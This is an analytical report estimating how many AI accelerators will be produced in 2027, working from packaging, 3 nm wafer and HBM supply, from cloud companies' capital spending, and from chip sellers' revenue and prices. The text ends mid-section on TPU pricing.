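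The risk of a shortfall comes mainly from equipment. Chen reported in July that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that TSMC had still not divided its orders among the toolmakers. A tool that arrives in the summer of 2027 adds little to that year's accelerator output. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin could take up to seven times as long to test as the Hopper generation, which would tie up test equipment even where packaging lines had spare capacity.

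### From packaging wafers to accelerators

ASE and Amkor should be able to package most of the CPUs. Their 466,000 wafers exceed the 370,000 that Morgan Stanley expects Venice and Vera to need. But those firms are expanding slowly, so Morgan Stanley expects TSMC to package some of the Venice CPUs, using about 80,000 wafers. UDN's article gives the 80,000 as a monthly figure, which cannot be right because it is part of an order of 210,000 for the year.

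Switch chips are harder to subtract because Morgan Stanley does not separate them from Broadcom's other work. If MediaTek supplies 3.6 million of Google's 8 million TPUs, as Morgan Stanley expects, Broadcom supplies the other 4.4 million. At 20 TPUs per wafer, the ratio in Morgan Stanley's MediaTek figures, Broadcom's TPUs need 220,000 wafers, which leaves 264,000 for its other chips. Broadcom also designs accelerators for other companies, so a reasonable guess is that half of those remaining wafers are for switches. Adding the wafers for Venice, Xilinx and Cisco brings the total deduction from TSMC's supply to about 230,000. This is probably a little low because it leaves out Nvidia's own switch chips.

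That leaves 1.62 million wafers in the middle case. The number of accelerators they yield depends mostly on the size of Rubin's package. Chipmakers measure large packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 mm². The largest interposer of the Blackwell period was 3.3 reticles, and about 16 fit on a wafer. TSMC was making interposers of 5.5 reticles in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. A square of that area is 69 mm on a side, and only nine fit on a wafer in straight rows and columns.

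Rubin has the same two-die layout as Blackwell, which suggests about 16 GPUs per wafer. But Wallstreetcn describes Rubin's package as larger, and demand forecasts suggest fewer than nine per wafer. If DIGITIMES is right about 8.6 million GPUs, Nvidia's 1.12 million wafers would give fewer than eight each, excluding the Vera CPUs. The true number could be higher, because some of those wafers are for switches and Nvidia may have reserved more than it will use. Twelve per wafer, the number that fit with an interposer of 4.5 reticles, is a sensible middle assumption.

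AMD's figures help check how many of the largest packages fit on a wafer. Morgan Stanley expects 500,000 to 650,000 units each of the MI455 and MI450. A broker cited in *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* from 聯合新聞網 (UDN) expects up to 15,000 MI455 racks, or 1.08 million accelerators at 72 per rack. UDN describes 210,000 wafers as all of TSMC's CoWoS-L orders, but Nvidia's demand is several times that, so the figure must be AMD's alone. Subtracting the 80,000 wafers for Venice leaves 130,000, which would mean eight to ten accelerators per wafer, and that fits the geometry of a 5.5-reticle package. Morgan Stanley's split by customer leaves AMD about twice as many wafers after Venice, so AMD may be reserving capacity it will not need in 2027.

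The next table applies these ratios to DIGITIMES's mix, with a packaging yield of 95% for Nvidia and AMD. The TPU and Trainium ratios come from forecasts of wafers and finished chips, so they already allow for failures.

| Designer | Accelerators, millions | Good packages per wafer | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.6 | 11.4 | 754,000 |
| Google | 8.0 | 20 | 400,000 |
| Amazon | 3.0 | 20 | 150,000 |
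| AMD | 1.1 | 8.6 | 128,000 |
| Others outside China | 1.6 | 15 | 107,000 |
| Total | 22.3 | 14.5 on average | 1.54 million |

At an average of 14.5 accelerators per wafer, 1.62 million wafers make 23.5 million accelerators, for a total of 27.2 million including Chinese ones. If Rubin's package takes up 5.5 reticles, the average falls to 12.5 and the total to about 24 million. If Rubin is no larger than Blackwell, the average is 16.5 and the total is over 30 million. Rubin's package size therefore affects the total more than whether TSMC reaches 200,000 or 220,000 wafers a month.

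The same broker's rack forecast supports DIGITIMES's count for Nvidia. The broker forecasts 101,000 Nvidia racks in 2027, which would hold about 7.3 million GPUs at 72 per rack. Nvidia also sells GPUs in smaller servers, which this total excludes.

### Intel's EMIB as extra capacity

EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the package's base, so it doesn't need a large interposer or a CoWoS wafer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use one version, EMIB-M, for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027. It expects Google to adopt another, EMIB-T, for a TPU in the first half of 2028. TrendForce thinks Google could start in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*.

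Neither firm gives a volume for these dates. DIGITIMES's figure of 26 million accelerators includes almost none packaged with EMIB, because TSMC's 85.8% share of packaging and China's 14.1% leave only 0.1%, or 26,000 accelerators. A plausible middle allowance for EMIB is a tenth of Amazon's output, or 300,000 accelerators. A quarter of its output would be about 800,000, and a delay could reduce the number to zero.

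At 20 chips per wafer, the middle allowance saves 15,000 CoWoS wafers, about 1% of supply. EMIB packages still need 3 nm dies and HBM, so they raise world output only if packaging is the binding constraint.

### Logic wafers

DIGITIMES expects 75.4% of 2027's accelerators, or 19.6 million, to use TSMC's 3 nm process. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, and DIGITIMES expects 257,000 a month by the end of 2027. If capacity rises in a straight line between those figures and chips are sold ten weeks after their wafers are finished, the capacity available for 2027 sales is about 2.6 million wafers. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was half that.

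TSMC's new 3 nm factory in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and its second Arizona factory in the third quarter, according to NOWNEWS (2026). Wafers finished after mid-October will mostly go into accelerators sold in 2028, so the Arizona factory will add very little to 2027 output.

UBS expects AI chips' share of 3 nm demand to rise from 35% in 2026 to 72% in 2027. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to take 86% of capacity. Both shares are much higher than any in 2025, and phone makers are losing share as a result. UBS expects Apple's share of 3 nm capacity to fall from 38% to 14%.

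To turn wafers into accelerators, SemiAnalysis's trade-off between smartphone chips and Rubins is the best available guide. It works out at about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, or 13.7 TPU v7s, since the same wafers could make 1.5 million of those instead. DIGITIMES's mix has about 7.6 million Rubins and 12 million other 3 nm accelerators, so it needs

7.6 million ÷ 6.4 + 12 million ÷ 13.7 ≈ 2.06 million wafers

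That is 79% of the supply, halfway between UBS's share and SemiAnalysis's. 3 nm wafers allow 18 million accelerators at a 72% share and 21.5 million at 86%. Adding 2.7 million made on TSMC's other processes and 3.7 million from China brings the world total to between 24.4 and 27.9 million.

This estimate may be too low, because the Rubin ratio may include the CPUs and switches in each system. If a wafer yielded ten Rubins, the same supply would allow about 31 million accelerators in the middle case. TSMC can also exceed its rated output by sending some production steps to other factories, and UBS expects 3 nm lines to run at 109% of capacity in 2027.

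Growth in 2 nm output helps accelerator production mainly because phone makers who move to 2 nm free up 3 nm lines. TSMC told investors in October that 2 nm output would more than double in 2027, and DIGITIMES expects it to reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. But only 6.6% of the accelerators, about 1.7 million, would use the process. At 14 accelerators per wafer, they would need roughly 120,000 wafers, less than a month's production at the year-end rate.

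### Memory

The most recent figures for 2027 HBM output are also the least well sourced. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, a Russian article that relays the Business Times, reports that Samsung's output will rise from 12 billion to 20 billion gigabytes and SK Hynix's from 18 billion to 24 billion. The unit must be gigabits, which are an eighth as large, because in March gmt8press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026* (2026) put Samsung's expected shipments for the year at over 10 billion gigabits.

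The two companies would therefore supply 44 billion gigabits in 2027, 47% more than in 2026. These figures exclude Micron. If Micron makes 15% of the world's HBM, the total is about 52 billion gigabits, or 6.5 billion gigabytes. Shifting the period eight weeks earlier reduces that to 6.15 billion gigabytes, because output is still growing.

DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory research service, expects custom accelerators to carry 216 or 288 gigabytes of memory each. If Nvidia's GPUs carry 288 gigabytes and all others carry the midpoint, 252, DIGITIMES's mix needs an average of 266 gigabytes per accelerator, or 280 after allowing for packaging losses. The memory supply is then enough for 22 million accelerators, or 25.7 million including Chinese ones, which depend on separate memory supplies.

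TrendForce's own forecast allows more. It expects HBM to grow from 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026 to 13% in 2027, according to DRAMeXchange. If ordinary DRAM grows by 15%, the rate in MegaObzor's article, HBM output rises by 74%:

(13 ÷ 87) ÷ (9 ÷ 91) × 1.15 ≈ 1.74

That would be enough for about 29 million accelerators, including China's. The calculation combines two forecasters' numbers and uses rounded shares, so it works better as a high case than as a correction to the suppliers' plans.

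Designers can also put less memory in each accelerator. TrendForce expects several of them to consider stacks of eight layers instead of twelve in 2027, to make more GPUs with the same amount of HBM, according to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. A Rubin with eight-layer stacks would have 192 gigabytes instead of 288. If half of Nvidia's GPUs used them, the middle estimate would rise by about 1.6 million accelerators. Half is close to the maximum, because Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start volume shipments of the eight-layer version only in the second quarter, according to Wang (2026), *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

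*TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. With 47% more output, HBM revenue would more than triple. A forecaster who assumed that accelerator output grows in line with HBM revenue would therefore predict over twice as many accelerators as the memory can supply.

### Which input runs out first

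| World output each input allows, millions of packages | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, including EMIB | 20.7 | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| Logic wafers | 24.4 | 26.2 | 29.8 |
| HBM | 23.7 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Output, set by the smallest | 21 | 26 | 30 |

Each case rests on different assumptions:

- **Low, 21 million:** TSMC reaches only 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month, Rubin's package takes up 5.5 reticles, and EMIB adds nothing. Packaging is the limit. Memory makers also deliver 10% less than planned, but that would matter only if packaging did better.
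- **Middle, 26 million:** Samsung and SK Hynix deliver what they plan, Micron makes 15% of the world's HBM, and nearly all accelerators keep their planned memory. HBM is the limit, by a small margin.
- **High, 30 million:** AI chips get 86% of 3 nm wafers and TSMC runs those lines at 109% of capacity. HBM grows as fast as TrendForce's shares suggest, and half of Nvidia's GPUs use eight-layer stacks. TSMC reaches 220,000 CoWoS wafers and Rubin's package is no larger than Blackwell's. Logic is the limit.

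Memory is the most likely constraint, at slightly better than even odds. In the middle case, it allows 2% less output than logic and 7% less than packaging, but both gaps are much smaller than the errors in the estimates. Evidence from outside the calculation somewhat strengthens the case for memory. Designers are considering using less memory per chip even though this reduces performance. TrendForce also forecasts a 122% rise in HBM prices, compared with a possible 20% for CoWoS and 5–10% for advanced wafers in reports cited by Tom's Hardware. Prices are an imperfect guide to scarcity, though, because TSMC also rations its capacity by deciding how much each customer gets. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described all three as in short supply at once.

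Several new memory factories will start up in the second half of 2027, but TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) expects no substantial output from them until 2028. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicts the industry's worst shortage ever in 2027, according to Reuters remarks relayed by TrendForce, though he has an interest in high prices. But the consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly that year (Chiang, 2026). Its forecast covers the whole memory market, so ordinary DRAM could become easier to buy while HBM stayed scarce.

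An input outside the table could still keep output below 26 million. DIGITIMES lists glass cloth, package substrates and circuit boards among the bottlenecks for 2027 but does not estimate how many accelerators they allow.

The middle case also supports DIGITIMES's 26 million less strongly than it appears to, because the mix of accelerators and the 3.7 million Chinese chips come from DIGITIMES, although the HBM supply figures come from elsewhere. If Google made two million fewer TPUs and Nvidia used the memory for Rubins, the total would fall by about 250,000, because each Rubin carries more memory than a TPU. An error in the Chinese count would change the total by the same number.

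## How to turn cloud companies' capital spending into a number of accelerators

Nine of the largest cloud companies will probably put more than $1.5 trillion into capital expenditure (capex, spending on long-lived assets) in 2027. On middling assumptions, that buys them about 19 million AI accelerators, with a reasonable range of 14 to 26 million. Other buyers bring the world total to about 24 million. The capex budget is fairly well known. Most of the uncertainty is in how much of it goes to accelerators, because it also pays for land, buildings, cooling, ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses.

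The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the companies.
2. Add up their capex for the year.
3. Remove what is not for AI.
4. Take the share of the remainder that goes on servers.
5. Take the accelerators' share of the server bill.
6. Divide by the average price of an accelerator.

As a formula,

accelerators = capex × AI share × server share × accelerator share ÷ price

Companies publish their capex every quarter and usually forecast it to within a few percent for the current year. Some also publish a rough split between servers and buildings. None of the big four reports how much it spends on accelerators, so the AI share, the accelerator share and the price are all estimates.

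### Which companies to count

TrendForce's October 2026 forecast covers Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. TrendForce expects their total capital spending to be $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*. Growth of 60% from $957 billion would give $1.53 trillion.

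Other forecasts are lower, largely because they count fewer companies. In July, Citi expected $801 billion from Alphabet ($308 billion), Amazon ($288 billion) and Meta ($205 billion), TradingPedia reported. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) thinks those three and Microsoft are likely to spend $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Nvidia's Colette Kress gave about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, as quoted in the German article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers six companies, including SpaceX, and "By 2027" presumably means spending in that year.

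| Forecaster | Companies counted | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | $801 billion |
| Fitzgerald | The same three and Microsoft | about $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | "Hyperscalers" | up to $1.163 trillion |
| Nvidia | Five largest hyperscalers | about $1.3 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | Five American and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |

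The forecasts are closer when they cover the same companies. TrendForce's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (August 2026) attributes nearly 90% of its 2026 total to the five American companies. The same share of $1.53 trillion is about $1.38 trillion, which is 6% above Nvidia's figure.

Citi's forecast is harder to reconcile with the $1.38 trillion total. Microsoft and Oracle would have to spend almost $580 billion between them to make up the difference, but Microsoft expects to spend $170 billion in 2026. So Citi does expect less spending, and its figures are also older.

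Bank analysts' consensus also looks lower, though it is a total for several years. Analysts' estimates collected by Visible Alpha put spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $5.3 trillion through 2030, according to CFO Dive. The same five companies planned to spend about $0.75 trillion in 2026, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). If the $5.3 trillion includes that year, the average for 2027 to 2030 is about $1.14 trillion a year, less than Nvidia and S&P expect for 2027.

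For 2026, TrendForce's total can be compared with what the companies themselves expect.

| Company | Capex expected for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Subtracting $730 billion from TrendForce's $957 billion leaves $227 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies. Based on TrendForce's August shares, the Chinese companies would account for about $90 billion of that, leaving nearly $140 billion for Oracle, twice what the August figures implied. Either TrendForce has sharply raised its estimates for these five companies, or it counts some spending that the big four leave out of their own forecasts. In the second case, $1.53 trillion is too high a starting point for shares calculated from the companies' accounts.

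Fiscal years can also cause mistakes here. Microsoft's $170 billion forecast is for calendar 2026, but 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* assigns it first to the fiscal year to June 2027 and later to calendar 2027. Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion by the end of September, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and expected to spend a little over $50 billion more by December.

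### From capex to AI servers

Amazon is the main example of a company with capex unrelated to data centres. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of Amazon's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026, although Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%. Growth rates in the same article imply 79% for the previous quarter, so 70% is a fair guess for a full year. At that share, Citi's forecast implies that about $86 billion of Amazon's 2027 capex would fall outside AWS, nearly 6% of the nine companies' total.

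Ordinary servers take up more of the capex than Amazon's warehouses do. TrendForce expects AI servers to bring in nearly $920 billion worldwide in 2027, about 81% of all server revenue. Buyers would then spend about $216 billion on other servers. If the nine companies buy half of those, and spend $40 on buildings and other equipment for every $60 of servers, ordinary computing takes 12% of their capex. Ordinary computing and Amazon's warehouses together take 18%, so 80% is a reasonable estimate of the AI share.

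TrendForce's server totals look sound. The research firm IDC counted $166.3 billion of server sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That is slightly more than a quarter of the $639 billion TrendForce expects for the year.

Alphabet and Microsoft publish figures that help estimate the share of capital spending that goes to servers. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. Microsoft splits its capital spending by how long the assets last. In its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) classed roughly two-thirds as short-lived, mainly CPUs and GPUs. By October the proportion was about 75%, up from 50% a year earlier.

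Both categories include more than servers. Alphabet's includes networking, and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) notes that Microsoft's short-lived assets include memory and storage that have become more expensive. A server share of 60% allows for some of this non-server spending. The rise at Microsoft also shows that one quarter's figure can be a poor guide to later quarters, because a company filling finished buildings spends more of its budget on servers than one still building.

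If 80% of the nine companies' capex goes to AI and 60% of that goes to servers, they spend 48% of their capex on AI servers, or $734 billion in 2027. Worldwide AI server revenue is about 60% of their capex that year, up from 50% in 2026. That ratio should be close to an upper limit on the share of their capex that goes to AI servers, because other companies buy AI servers too.

### From AI servers to accelerators

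A server's price covers processors, ordinary memory, storage, cooling and cabling as well as accelerators. A B200 costs about $35,000 by itself and $45,000 per chip in a complete rack, so accelerators make up about 78% of the rack's price. The share is lower for cheaper chips. If the equipment around a $12,000 TPU v7 also costs $10,000 per chip, the TPU makes up 55% of the total. A middle estimate of 65% allows for a mix of both chips and for the rising price of ordinary memory.

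That price matters because memory outside the accelerator adds to the server bill without adding any accelerators. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) goes much further, forecasting that memory of all kinds will take 68% of the cloud companies' capex in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's other forecasts. Its growth rates in August implied 2027 capex of about $1.4 trillion, of which some $940 billion would go to memory. That would leave only about $200 billion of the year's server revenue for every other component and the sellers' profits, yet Nvidia alone earned $65 billion in the quarter to October. The 68% is therefore no basis for calculating the accelerator share, though memory's share of capex will probably rise.

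The final factor is the average price. If Nvidia makes a third of the accelerators, as DIGITIMES expects, at $35,000 each, and the others cost $12,000 each, the average is about $20,000. At the HBM prices TrendForce expects for 2027, the memory in a typical accelerator would cost about $4,500 more than in 2026. If sellers raise their prices by exactly that amount, the average rises to roughly $25,000.

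Average accelerator prices differ widely among the nine companies, so a forecaster with a separate budget for each company should divide each budget by that company's own average. *Top cloud service providers reach combined $710bn capex* (ITWeb, 2026) reports TrendForce forecasts that Google's own TPUs would make up nearly 78% of the AI servers it received in 2026, while GPUs would make up nearly 60% of Amazon's and over 80% of Meta's. If the same shares apply to chips, and a GPU costs $35,000, a TPU or one of Meta's own chips $12,000, and a Trainium $4,000, then $10 billion buys about 590,000 accelerators for Google, 440,000 for Amazon and 330,000 for Meta.

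Multiplying the previous year's number of accelerators by the growth in capex avoids estimating these factors, but it assumes that none of them changes. TrendForce expects capex to grow by 60% in 2027, AI server revenue by 92% and AI server shipments by 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 41%. Starting from DIGITIMES's 15.8 million accelerators in 2026, growth in line with capex gives 25.3 million, and growth in line with server shipments gives 21.5 million. The second figure is too low if the number of accelerators per server rises.

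### The 2027 calculation

With the middle value of each factor, the calculation is

$1.53 trillion × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 ÷ $25,000 ≈ 19.1 million accelerators

| Factor | Fewest accelerators | Middle | Most accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Server share | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Accelerator share | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Price | $30,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Accelerators | 10.5 million | 19.1 million | 34.1 million |

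The outer columns are too extreme to use as forecasts, because they require all four factors to be wrong in the same direction. In the last column, the nine companies also spend $910 billion on AI servers, which would leave only $10 billion of TrendForce's $920 billion for everyone else. If the errors are independent, a range of 14 to 26 million accelerators is more realistic.

Changing one factor at a time shows which ones deserve the most work.

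| Change from the middle case | Accelerators | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Server share 10 points lower (50%) | 15.9 million | −3.2 million |
| Server share 10 points higher (70%) | 22.3 million | +3.2 million |
| Accelerator share 10 points lower (55%) | 16.2 million | −2.9 million |
| Accelerator share 10 points higher (75%) | 22.0 million | +2.9 million |
| Price 10% higher ($27,500) | 17.4 million | −1.7 million |
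| Price 10% lower ($22,500) | 21.2 million | +2.1 million |

A ten-point error in servers' share of capex changes the estimate more than a 10% error in the accelerator price, because ten points is a sixth of the 60% share used here. An error that large is quite possible, since Microsoft's share moved by 25 points in a year. A 10% error in total capex would change the estimate by only 1.9 million accelerators.

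Multiplying the shares together gives 31% of capex spent on accelerators. TrendForce expected ByteDance to spend over half of its 2026 capex on AI chips, which is more than the highest case in the table. ByteDance may rent more of its buildings or pay more for its chips than the American companies do, but the figure suggests that 31% is too low for some buyers.

The method can also be applied to 2026, for which TrendForce puts AI server revenue at $479 billion. If 65% of that goes to accelerators at the earlier average price of $20,000, it buys 15.6 million of them, close to DIGITIMES's figure of 15.8 million. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia had a larger share of the market in 2026 than DIGITIMES expects for 2027, so the average price was probably higher than $20,000.

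### Buyers outside the nine companies

Forecasts for 2026 imply that at least $170 billion of data-centre spending will come from outside the top nine companies. In June 2026, the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide data-centre capex of more than $1 trillion for the year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). A month earlier, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) had put the nine companies' capex at $830 billion, including Amazon's warehouses.

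Nvidia's accounts suggest that customers other than hyperscalers are even more important as buyers of accelerators. They provided $47.5 billion, or 44%, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Their share was 31% a year earlier, going by the growth rates that Tom's Hardware reports. Kress, Nvidia's CFO, expects it to reach roughly half. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, lists these buyers as governments, businesses and neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI accelerators.

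Outside customers' purchases are best added in dollars. At the October quarter's rate, they come to $190 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue includes the rest of the rack and some networking, so the right divisor is the price of a complete rack per GPU. At $50,000 per GPU, outside customers buy 3.8 million GPUs a year, which raises the total from 19.1 million to about 23 million. Using the 44% to scale up the whole 19.1 million would give 34 million, but that ratio applies only to Nvidia's products, and Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design for their own use.

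A shorter route to the world total starts from TrendForce's AI server revenue, which already includes every buyer:

$920 billion × 0.65 ÷ $25,000 ≈ 23.9 million accelerators

The spending figures match too. The nine companies' $734 billion and the outsiders' $190 billion add up to $924 billion. But this assumes that the outsiders' purchases stop growing in 2027, although they nearly tripled in the year to October 2026. If those purchases grew by half, to $285 billion, the nine companies would have $635 billion of AI servers left to buy, or 41% of their capex instead of 48%. At the same average price, that would buy 16.5 million accelerators. So the middle case probably gives the nine companies too large a share of the market, unless much of the outsiders' equipment also appears in the nine companies' capex.

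AI server revenue is the better starting point for estimating the world total, because the result does not depend on who buys what. If the errors in the accelerator share and the price are independent, the range is about 19 to 31 million accelerators. But TrendForce also forecasts server shipments, so the $920 billion revenue figure is probably based on a forecast of units, and dividing it by a price partly recovers that forecast.

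The nine companies' capex leaves out chips that Google sells, unless the buyer is one of the other eight. Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, and pays for them as inventory rather than capex. Citi expects about $62 billion of TPU revenue in 2027, which is about 1.6 million accelerators at the middle case's accelerator share and price.

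Adding the venture capital that AI start-ups spend on computing to cloud companies' capex would count some accelerators twice, because much of that money pays for renting accelerators that a cloud company has already bought. Kress estimates that AI start-ups raised over $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that about 70% of venture funding for AI goes on computing, which comes to roughly $280 billion.

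### Leases and rented capacity

Accounting rules treat some leases, called finance leases, much like purchases, and several companies include them in capex. Including these leases, the four largest American companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Their cash spending was about $203 billion, or 3% less.

The share of capex spent on servers has to be based on the same definition of capex as the total it is multiplied by. Microsoft's $41 billion of capex for the quarter to June included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mainly for large data-centre sites. Short-lived assets, meaning servers and other equipment, were two-thirds of the $41 billion but would be about 77% of capex excluding the leases. A forecaster who multiplied capex excluding leases by two-thirds would underestimate Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets by about $4 billion that quarter.

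Other leases never enter capex. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029, so most of the $41 billion is outside its capex. If the leases cover only the buildings, Meta still has to buy the servers. The method then misses few accelerators, and servers make up a larger share of Meta's capex. If a lease includes the accelerators, they are missing from the tenant's capex, and a forecaster has to look for them in the owner's.

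Adding up companies' capex counts an accelerator twice when it appears in the capex of both its buyer and the company that rents it from the buyer. Microsoft rents GPUs from neoclouds, and its capex in the quarter to September was $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion it had forecast because some of this rented capacity arrived late. The delay could lower Microsoft's capex only if that capex includes rented capacity. The neocloud also records its purchase of the GPUs as capex. At $50,000 per GPU, the shortfall of nearly $5 billion corresponds to at most 100,000 GPUs, and probably fewer because the rent also pays for buildings and power.

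No source gives the full size of this overlap. The safest approach is to count hardware under the company that first buys it and deduct rented capacity from the tenant's capex. If the amount to deduct isn't available, the forecaster can instead leave out the part of each neocloud's fleet that the nine companies have contracted.

### Payments before delivery

A budget for 2027 also pays for some accelerators that arrive later. TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% because of higher server and component prices and suppliers' demands for payment in advance. On a base of $957 billion, that adds $96 billion. None of these factors increases accelerator output in 2027, but putting the extra money through the formula at an unchanged price would add 1.2 million accelerators to the estimate.

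The size of the error depends on whether prepayments are new. Suppose the nine companies pay 10% of each year's capex in advance for the next year's deliveries. In 2027 they would pay $153 billion for 2028 deliveries, but they would also receive goods they had paid $96 billion for in 2026. Capex would then overstate spending on 2027's deliveries by about 4%. If prepayment only began in 2027, none of that year's deliveries would have been paid for in 2026, and the overstatement would be 11%.

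Purchase commitments extend even further ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not begun. These totals cover several years and include energy and inventory. Much of the money will appear in capex as Alphabet spends it, so adding the totals to a capex forecast would count that money twice. Server orders also run well ahead of deliveries. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter that ended in July and still had a backlog of $95 billion, which would take almost a year and a half to deliver at that rate.

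## How to turn chip sellers' revenue, guidance and prices into a number of accelerators

Chip sellers' revenue and guidance imply sales of about 25 million AI accelerators in 2027, with a reasonable range of 21 to 30 million. Nvidia accounts for nearly 10 million of them. This method avoids the hardest part of the capex calculation, because sellers' revenue doesn't include land or buildings. Its main weakness is that it depends on prices, which Nvidia rarely discloses and plans to raise in fiscal 2028.

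### Nvidia's past sales

The chip sales dataset from Epoch AI applies the method to chips that Nvidia has already sold. For each quarter since 2022, Epoch AI takes four steps:

1. Start with Nvidia's compute revenue, which is its data-centre revenue without networking, and remove 1–5% for software and cloud services.
2. Split the remainder among GPU models, based on what Nvidia tells investors about each.
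3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then report the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia earned $43.03 billion from compute and $8.19 billion from networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Removing 3% for software and cloud services leaves $41.7 billion. The B300 brought in two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter. If 5% of the $41.7 billion still came from H100s and H200s, the calculation is:

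| Model | Revenue | Average price | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,200 | 612,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,200 | 355,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 82,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million |

These prices are the geometric means of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI treats price errors as proportional, so a price of half the estimate is as likely as one of twice the estimate. If all three prices were at the bottom of their ranges, the total would be 1.19 million GPUs, and if all were at the top, it would be 0.92 million.

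Epoch AI has had one good opportunity to check its model's results against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

The Hopper result is the weaker test because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly after its count of H100s and H200s exceeded the number Nvidia had disclosed. The excess appeared when Epoch AI fixed a bug, found in January 2026, that had made its code use higher prices than intended, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch AI's Blackwell count is 15% below Nvidia's. If Epoch AI has Blackwell's revenue right, Nvidia's count implies an average price of about $33,000 per GPU, compared with $39,000 in the model. A forecast that uses Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may therefore undercount GPUs.

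### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's revenue instead. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its fiscal 2025. Custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, and the rest was networking. Google accounted for roughly $12 billion of the $13 billion.

Epoch AI then estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost:

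price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The production cost covers the logic die, memory, packaging, power hardware and assembly. A TPU v7 that costs Broadcom $5,000 would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Plausible margins of 50–65% give prices from $10,000 to $14,300. Outside estimates for the same chip run from $8,000 to $13,000.

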